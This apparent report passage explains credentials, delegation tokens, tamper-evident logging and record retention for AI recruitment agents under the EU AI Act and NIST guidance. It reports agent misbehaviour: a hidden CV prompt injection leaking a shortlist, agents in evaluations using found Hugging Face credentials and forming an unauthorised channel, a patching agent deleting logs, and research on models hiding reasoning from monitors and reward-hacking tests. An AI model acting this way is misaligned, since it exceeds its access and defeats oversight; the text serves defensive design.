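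The AI Act does not strictly require a separate credential, but a provider whose agent uses email and databases will find it hard to show compliance with Article 15 without one. The Dublin company should not wait until December 2027, because the GDPR already requires appropriate security for applicants' data.

### Setting up the credential

In its August blog post, NIST recommends treating agents as separate entities with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, all tied to the user or system that operates them. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that when an agent uses an employee's account, the log does not show whether the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task.

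The employer starts by entering the agent in its identity register, next to staff and other software. The entry could name a responsible owner, the seller, the version, the approved tools and a review date. There is no agreed list of fields, and Booth and colleagues asked the public in their concept paper which ones are essential. The employer has four local companies, so it makes sense to register a separate agent for each. The Dublin agent then cannot open London's files, and the employer can stop one agent without stopping the others.

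Next, each agent needs a way to prove its name, such as a key. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warns that attackers can steal keys when organisations never change them, share them across several agents or protect them poorly. An organisation can reduce this risk by giving every agent its own key, replacing it often and keeping it out of configuration files, notes and logs, where NIST says people often leave keys unprotected.

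SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard that avoids stored keys. When the Dublin agent starts, a small program on the same machine checks facts about the agent, such as where it is running and which software package launched it. If the facts match the register, the agent receives a certificate that contains its name and is often valid for about an hour. The agent renews the certificate automatically and never needs a password. SPIFFE works best on servers that the employer controls. An agent on an employee's laptop is harder to register centrally and more likely to depend on keys stored in local files.

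The agent shows its certificate through mutual TLS. Ordinary TLS encrypts connections to secure websites, and the browser checks the website's certificate without showing one of its own. In mutual TLS, both sides show a certificate, and each proves that it holds the matching private key by signing part of the opening exchange. Neither private key is sent over the network. This identifies the Dublin agent to the mail server, but does not establish whom the agent is working for or what it may do.

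#### Recording the delegation

The permission to work for someone needs its own record. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, illustrates the problem with an example. Alice lets Bob read a file by adding him to its access list. Bob wants Carol to read it too, but only Alice can change the list. If Alice is away, Bob will probably lend Carol his login, and the system will record Carol's actions as his. People give agents their passwords for the same reason.

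OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for granting software limited access without sharing a password. A central authorisation server issues an access token, a piece of data that the software presents with each request. The token can specify what the software may do, which system should accept it and when it expires. An API key is a simpler alternative, usually a fixed string that gives anyone who has it access to a whole service.

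### One invitation, from recruiter to mail server

Suppose a recruiter in Dublin asks the agent to invite five candidates for an engineering job. With SPIFFE, mutual TLS and OAuth in place, the request could go through these steps:

1. The recruiter logs in and receives a token that only the recruitment agent accepts.
2. The recruiter gives the instruction, and the agent receives it together with the token.
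3. The agent sends the recruiter's token to the authorisation server, identifies itself with its own certificate, and asks for a new token for the mail server.
4. The authorisation server checks that the recruiter may send invitations for this job and that the agent may do so for recruiters. It issues a token that covers only what both may do.
5. The agent connects to the mail server by mutual TLS and presents the new token with each email.
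6. The mail server checks the certificate, the token's signature, its expiry and its permissions, then sends the email and records both names.

The token from step 4 is the record of the delegation. It might contain the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Acting for | The recruiter |
| Acting party | The Dublin recruitment agent |
| Accepted by | The mail server |
| Permission | Send interview invitations for the engineering job |
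| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue |
| Bound to | The agent's certificate |

Exchanging the recruiter's login token for a new one lets the mail server identify both the recruiter and the agent, and gives the agent fewer rights than the recruiter. Forwarding the original token would be less work to build, but the mail server could then identify only the recruiter, and the agent could do everything the recruiter can.

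Longer chains of delegation are harder to handle. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for several people within a single task and pass work to subagents with permissions derived from its own. If the recruitment agent started a subagent to find free meeting rooms, the subagent would need a token that allows only room bookings. A proposed standard called Transaction Tokens would carry the original context through the chain, so that permissions shrink with each handover.

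### Limiting access to the task

In the example, the agent may send invitations but only draft rejections. A basic OAuth permission such as "send mail" cannot express that difference, because the mail server handles both kinds of email alike. NIST mentions an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a token describe a permission in detail, for instance the type of message and the job it concerns. The employer also needs software in front of the mail server to read and enforce these details.

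The timing of a permission check matters as much as what it covers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a customer support agent with an outside scheduling component. The organisation grants the component broad access at start-up without reviewing it properly. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent continues to rely on permissions that it checked once and stored. Nothing separates this agent from those that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker reaches them too. Checking permissions at every call and separating the agents would have limited the damage.

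Another of the agencies' examples shows why the authorisation server should also check the person's rights. An agent that installs security patches has broad write access to company devices. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Under the rule in step 4, it could have deleted them only if the insider also had the right to do so.

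### A stolen key and a stolen token

If nobody notices the theft, a thief who copies a 90-day key when it is issued can use it for 90 days, compared with ten minutes for the token in the example. If the theft happens at a random moment before expiry, the thief has on average 45 days with the key and five minutes with the token.

These figures overstate the difference in harm. Software can copy the files of Dublin's 500 monthly applicants in well under ten minutes, so a short token lifetime mainly prevents a thief from coming back. It helps even less if the agent uses a stored 90-day secret to obtain its ten-minute tokens, because the thief will take the secret instead. An attacker who controls the agent can request new tokens.

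Binding the token to the agent protects against the most common kind of theft, where a token leaks through a log or a tool that mishandles it. The mail server in the example accepts the token only over a connection that uses the agent's certificate, so a copy is useless without the private key. Where mutual TLS is impractical, the software can instead sign each request with a private key, using a standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP).

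NIST's guidelines on tokens, IR 8587, are for federal agencies and cloud providers. According to FedScoop, they emphasise verifying tokens, controlling them from issue to expiry, secure design and continuous monitoring. NIST's August blog post still links to the draft, which the final version has replaced. The employer could reasonably ask its cloud provider whether it follows the guidelines.

### Renewing and revoking credentials

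To stop the Dublin agent, the employer disables it in the register, and the authorisation server stops issuing it tokens. A mail server that checks only the signature and expiry date will still accept the last token until it expires, so the agent can keep sending email for up to the token's full lifetime after the employer disables it. If ten minutes is too long, the mail server has to check every request with the authorisation server or block the agent's certificate directly.

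An agent can have access to many connected services, which makes revocation harder. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises a May 2026 NIST workshop where more than 400 participants discussed how isolating one machine may not contain such an agent. NIST's report lists credential revocation among the areas that need more attention. The employer can prepare by recording in the register every outside service that has issued the agent a key of its own.

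Credentials can also cause problems without an attack. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes risks identified by a group at the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation. An agent's identity can remain after the agent is gone, and unused credentials can remain valid. The group also describes "identity drift", in which an agent gains new abilities while its permissions and the trust placed in it stay the same. For example, a new version of the recruitment agent might be able to read video interviews. Renewal is a good time to catch this, provided the owner reviews the permissions and does not just extend the expiry date.

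Forgotten credentials are more dangerous with agents than with conventional software, because an agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it. During cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and used them to get into the company's systems. An investigation by the research organisation METR found that about 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised communication channel and that around 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Biometric Update.

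### The confused deputy

A program with legitimate authority can be tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. The programmer Norm Hardy named this the "confused deputy" problem in 1988. He described a compiler that had permission to write to a company's billing file. When a user asked the compiler to save output under that file's name, it overwrote the billing records, although no one had hacked it.

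The purchasing agent in the joint guidance, whose logs looked normal while an attacker used its access, is an example of this. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners blame several weaknesses, including that the organisation reviewed the agent's permissions only at deployment and that other agents came to trust its output without checking. The attacker then needed only to send carefully worded requests. Tools that search for abnormal behaviour may also miss an attacker who uses a trusted identity.

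The recruitment agent could fail in the same way. Suppose an applicant hides an instruction in a CV, in white text on a white background, to email the shortlist to the applicant's address. The applicant has no right to see the shortlist, but the agent can read it and send email. If the agent obeys, the shortlist leaks without anyone stealing a password. The certificate and token are genuine, the recruiter did log in, and the log correctly records that the Dublin agent sent an email on the recruiter's behalf.

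To prevent this, the employer would have to limit what the email can contain, for example to a fixed text with a time and a place and no attachments. Software outside the language model has to enforce that limit, because the hidden sentence may already have altered the model's output. Better credentials alone would not be enough, nor would a rule that the agent may write only to applicants, since the attacker is one of them. Biometric Update reports that NIST also combines several measures against the confused deputy problem: recorded delegation, minimal access, rules kept separate from the agent, and access decisions that always give the same result for the same request.

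### NIST's ten tenets

These measures are among the ten design principles that Booth and three co-authors set out for NIST in October. As Biometric Update summarises them, every agent should have its own accountable identity, distinct from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when the stakes are higher. The agent's permissions should stay separate from its decisions about what to try. Its actions should go into a tamper-evident record that it cannot change.

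The tenets apply to both companies and consumers, and organisations are meant to adapt them to the risk of the agent's transactions, the environment it runs in, and the data and tools it can use. An agent that only books rooms could justify a simpler arrangement than one that ranks applicants. The Dublin agent's set-up follows most of the tenets with existing technology. Keeping permissions accurate as work passes through several agents is difficult, which is probably one reason NIST admits that current standards fall short.

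Most responses to the concept paper came with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said that respondents disagreed on whether to adapt existing standards or replace them, and that the larger group wanted to adapt them. In a public comment under NIST's August post, someone at the identity company Hushmesh argued for replacement because an agent's credential is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it, including its staff, servers and key storage. When agents from several organisations work together, the commenter argued, each of them has to trust all the others' arrangements. Hushmesh sells an alternative, but the argument is sound, and it is a reason to keep chains of agents short.

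For now, adapting what exists is the only practical choice. Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026) reported that nobody had ratified a single standard for agent identity by mid-year. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and invites further feedback, with no fixed deadline, on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. A company that buys an identity system for agents today should check that it can export its register and replace its token format later.

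### Consumer agents, outside agents and borders

All of this assumes that the employer controls the agent, but applicants have agents too. When the recruitment agent receives a request to move an interview, the employer has to decide whether it came from the applicant, an agent the applicant authorised, or a malicious bot. NIST acknowledges that companies have little or no control over the identity of consumer agents and may not be able to tell them from people, especially if users have shared their passwords. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at agent credentials tied to the user's identity, but this work is at an early stage.

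The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* calls for ways to let an agent log in for a person without exposing that person's main credentials. Biometric Update reported that the chief technology officer of iProov, a biometrics company, is concerned about agents that can show a valid passkey login when nobody has verified what the user wanted. Even with a secure login, an applicant's agent could prove whom it works for and still withdraw the wrong application. For now, the employer could let agents ask for new interview times but require the applicant to confirm a withdrawal in person.

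Agents from other companies raise similar questions. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* describes the planned NIST demonstration as focused on agents inside an organisation, where the organisation can see and control the agents and the systems they use. NIST has since added consumer uses, but an agent from an unknown company remains the hardest case. A certificate might show that the degree verification agent from the earlier example belongs to the verification company, but not that its answer about the engineering degree is correct or that the company is allowed to process the candidate's data.

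Getting an agent's credential accepted in another country is harder legally than technically. The employer's four companies can configure their systems to accept one another's SPIFFE certificates. But no EU, US or Five Eyes rule discussed here obliges an outside organisation to recognise an agent's credential from another country, or gives the credential a particular legal effect. Several industry groups hope to fill this gap. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector to govern them*, lists the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation as one of them. The foundation oversees a worldwide system of company identification codes. Such a code could show which company stands behind an agent, but not what that company has allowed the agent to do.

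The EU's digital identity wallets might one day help to identify agents. Under Regulation (EU) 2024/1183, each member state must offer people and companies a wallet by the end of 2026 and recognise wallets from the other member states. The regulation does not provide for wallets that belong to software. The Dublin company could perhaps use its own wallet to sign a statement that the agent may act for it, and the agent could carry that statement next to its certificate. Letting the agent operate the wallet would be more doubtful, because the regulation requires that the user alone controls what the wallet shares. It is hard to see how an agent that presents its owner's documents unattended would meet that condition. Outside the EU, the London, Sydney and California offices could accept the signed statement, but the regulation would not require them to.

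## Recording what the agent did

The Dublin agent's certificate and token identify it and the recruiter it works for when it sends an email. Months later, the company has to rely on the log. For example, the agent moved the Dublin engineering candidate to the bottom of the list because another company's degree verification agent gave a wrong answer. If the candidate complains, an investigator will need to find out which agent changed the ranking, for which recruiter, with what permission, using what information and with what result, and who approved the rejection.

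*Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) argues that the record should also show why the system allowed each action. Goli, an engineer at the US bank Capital One, wants software outside the model to make every access decision and record it with the version of the policy that applied. A list of the agent's current permissions can't replace this record, because someone may have changed them since the action.

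Goli also wants a record of where each important piece of information came from and when the agent retrieved it. This record matters most in the candidate's case, because without it the log would show a strong applicant dropping to last place for no visible reason, and the employer might never discover that the error came from an outside source.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that an identical prompt may lead an agent to take different actions. The investigator therefore cannot fill gaps in the log by running the agent again, and anything not logged is probably lost.

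### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For the recruitment agent, this duty starts on 2 December 2027. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that records filled in by hand do not count, and that logging must continue through every release until the company retires the system.

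The logs have to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations where the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a substantial modification;
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

For the first purpose, the seller could record the model version next to every ranking. If applicants over 50 suddenly rank lower after an update, the seller can then use the log to find when the change began. For the second, the seller could collect errors and cases where recruiters overruled the agent. The Dublin recruiters, who have to monitor the agent in use, would need to see failed tool calls and unusual rankings soon enough to act on them.

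The Act does not prescribe a format or, for most systems, any particular fields. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires only a level of traceability that suits the system's intended purpose. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* concludes that the provider must use its risk assessment and the intended purpose to decide what data to record. The seller would therefore list the ways its agent could harm an applicant and determine what record would reveal each one.

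A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), lists what a log entry commonly contains, including a unique identifier, the time, the user or system involved, the model version and its settings, the input and its source, the output, and any alerts. For a system that evaluates employees for promotion, a use close to recruitment, the guide suggests recording details including each candidate's profile and scores, the assessors' notes, the decision and the reasons for it. The guide dates from December 2025, before the AI Act was amended in 2026, but National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the amendment left the Act's core requirements unchanged.

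AESIA also suggests an alert when the promotion system often favours one gender or ethnicity. This is sensible but difficult, because the employer must know applicants' gender or ethnicity to detect the pattern. Many applicants will not have given that information, and data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for instance from camera images. The logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The recruitment agent does not identify anyone in this way, so the list does not bind the seller. It is still a useful model for recording a decision about a person, since it covers when the system acted, what it compared, and who checked the result.

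### The unfinished logging standards

European standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published in the Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the first such standard under the AI Act, which deals with quality management. The standard does not settle what a log should contain.

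Two draft standards deal with logging, and the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, is further along. National standards bodies could vote on the version in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the draft had just reached the final-draft stage, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* still lists it as a final draft.

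The European draft, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Smith describes a deliberate split in which the international standard provides the technical basis, and the European one refers to it and links it to the Act. A seller will therefore need both. The May draft covers only logging, although older guides say prEN 18229-1 also covers transparency and human oversight.

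VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, describes an earlier version of the international draft. In that version, normal operation, automated checks and human intervention each trigger a log entry. When something fails, the entry should record the error and its severity, any further attempts, the fallback and whether the system told a user. If the recruitment agent could not reach the calendar and guessed a free time, such a log would record this. The draft includes a sample data structure but imposes no fixed format.

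The European draft groups events by the purposes in Article 12 and calls for providers to keep reassessing which ones to log. Reassessment suits agents because their tools change often. But the drafts cover AI systems in general, and Nannini and colleagues cite a report in which The Future Society, a policy organisation, concluded that the planned standards will probably not fully address the risks of agents. The seller can organise its log around the drafts now, as long as it can add fields later without losing old entries.

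### More specific rules from the agencies and the US government

The joint guidance is voluntary, but it is much more detailed than Article 12 about what to record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend recording each tool call and its result in human-readable form, as well as all exchanges between agents and all changes to identities and privileges. They also recommend monitoring user prompts and the agent's memory, internal reasoning and decisions, and isolating agents so that they have no write access to the logs.

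Other software can record an agent's actions in a log that the agent cannot write to. Each request from the recruitment agent to the database, calendar or mail server could pass through a gateway that the employer controls. The gateway would copy each request and response to a separate log server before passing them on. The agent would have no account on that server, so it could not edit the entries even if an attacker controlled it.

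According to Biometric Update's summary of the October tenets, NIST wants a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter. Separating the agent from the log stops the agent from altering it, but an administrator could still change an entry. Tamper evidence means a later check would reveal the change, whoever made it. The summary does not mention the agent's intentions, which Booth and colleagues had asked about in February. Recording only actions is easier, because a gateway can observe actions but not intentions.

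In August 2021, before today's AI agents, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-21-31, which sets binding rules for what US federal agencies record about events on their systems. It does not bind private employers. Unlike Article 12, it names basic fields, such as an accurate time, the type of event, the user and, where appropriate, the command. It also calls for agencies to protect collected logs with cryptographic methods and check them periodically. The office wrote it for cyber security investigations, so it has no field for a model's version or for the documents that influenced a decision.

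One log can serve all of these rules. The gateway's records of tool calls cover most of what the joint guidance recommends, and they would probably also meet Article 12 if they included the model version and the sources.

### A sample log entry

Suppose the software records the moment when the agent moved the engineering candidate to the bottom of the list. All details are invented.

| Field | Content |
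|---|---|
| Entry and task | Entry 10,000; task ENG-204 |
| Time | 18 January 2028, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Agent | Dublin recruitment agent, version 4.2, with the serial number of its certificate |
| Acting for | Recruiter R-17 |
| Permission | Rank applicants for job ENG-204; token number and expiry time |
| Access decision | Allowed under ranking policy, version 9 |
| Model | Name, version and settings |
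| Information used | Application A-3391; answer from the degree verification agent, received at 10:41:58 |
| Action | Change the candidate's place in the applicant database |
| Result | Moved from place 8 to place 60 of 60; database confirmed the change |
| Stated reason | "Degree could not be verified" |
| Approval | Not required for ranking; required before a rejection goes out |
| Integrity | Hash of the previous entry; signature of the logging service |

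The entry contains the token's number instead of the token itself, which anyone who read the log could try to use. It also refers to the application by number instead of copying the candidate's name and CV. The investigator can look up the documents in a separate store with stricter access.

An investigator who knew the source and time of the answer could trace the mistake to the verification company within minutes. The entry does not show that anybody considered the rejection, so the investigator would turn to a later entry, in which recruiter R-17 approved the email. If that entry recorded the size of the batch and how long the recruiter had it open, rather than only "approved", it might show that the recruiter approved 52 rejections in nine seconds.

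### What the agent's written reasoning can prove

The stated reason is the easiest part of the sample entry to read and the least reliable. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and the joint guidance recommends monitoring it. But a model produces this text the same way it produces its other output, and the text may omit the factors that led to its decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in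 about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%.

A similar gap in recruitment could hide discrimination. If an agent ranked a candidate lower because of their address or year of graduation, its recorded reasoning might mention only work experience. An employer that relied on that record could unknowingly give a tribunal the wrong reason for the decision.

Written reasoning is still worth recording. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes models that cheated on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. A second model caught far more of the cheating when it could read the first one's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But a model trained to avoid suspicious reasoning learned to cheat without writing about it. Reasoning that shows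 no sign of cheating is therefore weaker evidence than reasoning that reveals it, though both experiments used older models and the rates for current ones may differ.

An investigator who suspects age discrimination can give the same model the same application with only the graduation year changed, repeat each version many times to even out random variation, and compare the rankings. This requires the complete input and access to the same model version. Model makers retire old versions, so the test may no longer be possible when a complaint arrives years later. An employer that wants this evidence should run such tests while the agent is in use and keep the results.

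The model's raw reasoning may not be available, because some model makers give customers only a summary of it, which another model may have written. The log should state whether it contains the raw reasoning or a summary.

### Making later changes detectable

Help Net Security describes a method of chained signatures, which relies on a hash function. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different string. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same string.

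The logging service calculates the hash of each entry together with the hash of the entry before it. If *e*ₙ is the text of entry *n* and *H* is the hash function, the chain is:

*h*₁ = *H*(*e*₁)

*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ joined to *h*ₙ₋₁)

The service then signs each *h*ₙ with a private key that the agent does not hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures.

The employer's agents record 12 steps for each of 2,000 applications a month, or 24,000 entries. Suppose someone edits entry 10,000 so that the candidate appears to have been last from the start. The entry no longer matches its hash, and every later hash depends on that one. The forger could recalculate all 14,001 hashes from that point in a fraction of a second, but would also need the private key to sign each one again.

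The protection therefore depends on who holds the key. If the employer's own IT department holds it, the signed log proves little in a dispute with the candidate, because the department could have rewritten the chain. The employer can prevent this suspicion by sending the latest signed hash to an outside timestamping service every day. The employer would then have to alter the outside copy as well to change an older entry unnoticed. The daily hash should include the number of entries, because otherwise someone could cut off the end of the log and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid.

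A related method arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. About 15 hashes are then enough to show that an entry belongs to the 24,000-entry log. The employer could give a regulator the entry on the engineering candidate and prove that it is original without revealing anything about the other applicants.

Neither method can show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the verification agent gave a false answer, the chain preserves it. If the agent used a tool that bypasses the gateway, the log has no entry for that use, but the chain is still valid. In the joint guidance's example of the hijacked purchasing agent, signatures would have proved only that nobody had changed the misleading log.

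A second, independent record can expose gaps in the agent's log. If the agent's log contains 40 emails for a day and the mail server's log contains 41, someone should look into the extra one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs. They also recommend alerts for when an agent's behaviour differs from its stated intentions.

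Article 12 does not mention tamper evidence. Courts regularly consider ordinary business records and decide how much weight to give them, so a Help Net Security article goes too far when it argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it unnoticed. A log that omits important events would not satisfy the aim of Article 12 even if it were perfectly signed, although the article, whose author is building a tool for signing logs, suggests that any properly signed chain does. Signing is still worthwhile, because it is cheap and spares the employer an argument about whether its log is genuine.

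### How long to keep the log

Under Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act, providers and deployers must keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can set a different period. Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the records those rules already require.

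Both duties apply only to logs under the company's control. If the seller runs the agent on its own servers, the seller may hold most of the log, and the Dublin company may have only what its own mail server and database recorded. The Dublin company should make sure that the contract gives it access to the seller's part of the log, including after the contract ends. Both companies may be unable to get the verification company's log.

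| Rule | Who must comply | Records | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | Appropriate to the purpose, at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | Appropriate to the purpose, at least six months |
| GDPR | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | Any personal data, including in logs | No longer than necessary |
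| California civil rights regulations | Employers and others that the regulations cover | Employment records, including data from automated decision systems | Four years from the record or the decision, whichever is later |
| US federal employment regulations | Private employers | Applications and other hiring records | One year from the record or the decision, whichever is later |
| Memorandum M-21-31 | Federal agencies | Most types of system log | 12 months in active storage, then 18 months in an archive |
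| Joint guidance | Nobody (voluntary) | Comprehensive agent logs | None given |

The California office has had to follow the state's rule since October 2025, while the AI Act's six-month retention rule does not yet bind the Dublin company. The California rule covers both the data that goes into an automated decision system and the data that comes out. A short entry with a ranking is therefore unlikely to be enough, and the office should also keep the application and other inputs. The seller may have to keep its share of the data for the same period if it counts as the employer's agent.

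Keeping logs for only six months can be lawful and still be too short. In Ireland, a rejected job applicant generally has six months to bring a discrimination claim, and the authorities can extend this to twelve. An employer that deleted its logs after six months might receive a claim just after losing the evidence. Organisations also discover some incidents late. Goli describes a case in which an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026. Services Australia, the agency concerned, learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. A system that deleted its logs after 30 or 60 days would by then have had no logs from the day of the intrusion.

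#### What storage costs

A 4 KB entry has room for the fields in the sample. A 200 KB entry could also hold the full text that the model received and wrote at that step. For all four offices together, 24,000 entries a month take up the following space:

| Period | 4 KB a step | 200 KB a step |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 96 MB | 4.8 GB |
| Six months | 576 MB | 28.8 GB |
| Four years | 4.6 GB | 230.4 GB |

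Even the largest figure fits on an ordinary laptop. Storing that much in the cloud would cost less than five dollars a month at a typical price of two cents per gigabyte a month. Searching the log is the bigger problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agent logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes important information hard to find. They recommend methods that save space without losing critical information. In the example, the model's input may include the same CV in most of the 12 steps, so the employer could store it once and refer to it in each entry.

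#### The case for keeping less

Data protection law limits the log more than storage does. After four years, the log would cover 96,000 applications, most from people the employer never hired. Under the GDPR, the Dublin company may collect only the personal data it needs and must delete that data once the need ends. UK law sets the same limits for London. Applicants can also ask for a copy of their data, including any log entries about them. A thief who broke into the log server would find years of CVs in one place.

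It would therefore be a mistake to meet every retention rule by keeping all records in every office for four years. California's rule gives the Dublin company no reason to keep an Irish applicant's CV that long. With a separate log for each office, the employer can keep the California records for four years and choose a shorter period in Dublin, perhaps a little over twelve months to cover late claims. Even if the log stores the full text, the California office's 500 applications a month would take up 57.6 GB over four years.

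The employer can also keep different parts of the log for different lengths of time. In Dublin, it could delete the full text once the period for claims ends and keep a record without personal details for longer, to study how the agent's rankings change. Removing names will not always make the record anonymous, because an unusual career can identify someone.

Keeping personal data outside the chain lets the employer delete it without altering the chain, where every change is visible. The chained entry contains only a hash of the CV combined with a long random number, and both the CV and the number are in the separate store. When the period ends, the employer deletes both. The chain is still valid, and nobody can use the remaining hash to test whether a particular CV was there.

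AESIA recommends authorising and documenting every deletion, and not destroying records involved in legal proceedings without permission. A complaint from the engineering candidate should therefore suspend the automatic deletion of everything under task ENG-204, including the other 59 applicants' entries, which show how the agent treated comparable people.

### Where logs usually fail

#### Shared accounts

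If an agent uses a person's account, no one can tell from the log which of them acted. The OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry body that develops login standards, reports that members of its working group have seen AI assistants at private equity firms log in to email and document systems this way.

NIST also discusses non-repudiation, which means that people cannot credibly deny what they did. If the agent shares recruiter R-17's account, the recruiter can blame the agent for any email, and the employer cannot use the log to disprove this. The employer may also need to show that a recruiter really decided on a rejection, because the GDPR restricts significant decisions that a machine takes alone. A log that attributes everything to the recruiter cannot show this, even when the recruiter did decide.

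#### Records scattered across agents

The joint guidance gives an example in which three agents together make a wrong payment. Fragmented logs and opaque reasoning make it hard to explain the outcome, assign responsibility or demonstrate compliance. Even with a complete log from each agent, an investigator may be unable to match an instruction in the first log to an action in the third.

The simplest remedy is a shared task number, such as ENG-204, which every agent and tool includes in its entries. Their clocks also have to agree. If the verification agent's clock were 15 seconds fast, its answer would carry the time 10:42:13, and the recruitment agent would appear in the log to have lowered the ranking before it had the answer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a unified log for all exchanges between agents. They also caution that tools may work outside the part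 of the system the organisation monitors.

Unified logging is easiest inside one company. For agents that work across companies, the early IETF draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (May 2026) proposes common records that would join separate logs into a single verifiable trail. Until such a standard exists, the seller's contract with the verification company should require that company to store the task number and keep its log for as long as the employer keeps its own.

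#### Agents that can delete their own logs

The joint guidance describes a patching agent that deleted firewall logs at an insider's request. The agent's broad write access covered the logs, so it could delete them without malfunctioning or resisting supervision. An agent short of disk space could do the same damage with no attacker involved.

The six agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it. The employer can go further and give no agent a delete command for the log server. A separate program, with its own credential, would remove entries when their retention period ends and log each deletion.

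Attackers can also compromise the log through a model that reads it. The guidance recommends combining human review with automated analysis, and many companies will use a language model for the automated part. If an applicant has hidden an instruction in a CV, the full-text log will contain it and the reviewing model will read it. That model should therefore have permission only to read the log and raise an alert.

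## Preparing the documents each authority can ask for

The log records that the Dublin agent moved the engineering candidate from eighth place to last, but not whether the seller tested what happens when a verification service gives a wrong answer. A record of that testing belongs in the compliance file, which people write before the agent starts work and revise when the agent changes. An authority investigating a complaint would compare the file with the log. If the seller wrote in the file that the agent refers doubtful qualifications to a recruiter, the authority should be able to check in the log whether it did.

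### Who can demand the EU file

From 2 December 2027, the national market surveillance authorities that enforce the AI Act can require the seller to hand over the documents for its recruitment agent. Nannini and colleagues point out that these authorities can also request source code and use their powers remotely, so the seller's US address offers little protection.

Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, an equality body investigating discrimination can also get the documents by asking the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. The engineering candidate has no right to read the seller's file, but if the candidate complains to the equality body, that body could obtain the file for its investigation.

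The amendment makes the Commission's AI Office solely responsible, with some exceptions, for supervising agents whose model and system come from the same company or group. The seller licenses its model from another firm, so national authorities supervise it. If the model maker sold its own recruitment agent, the AI Office could inspect its premises and order it to retain documents. The office could charge the company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it refused to cooperate.

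A provider that neglects its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* gives a separate maximum of €7.5 million or 1% for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority. In both cases, the limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized companies. The amendment extends the lower limit to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. A seller with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €15 million for a missing file if it counts as large, but up to €3 million if it counts as a small mid-cap.

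### What the seller has to write

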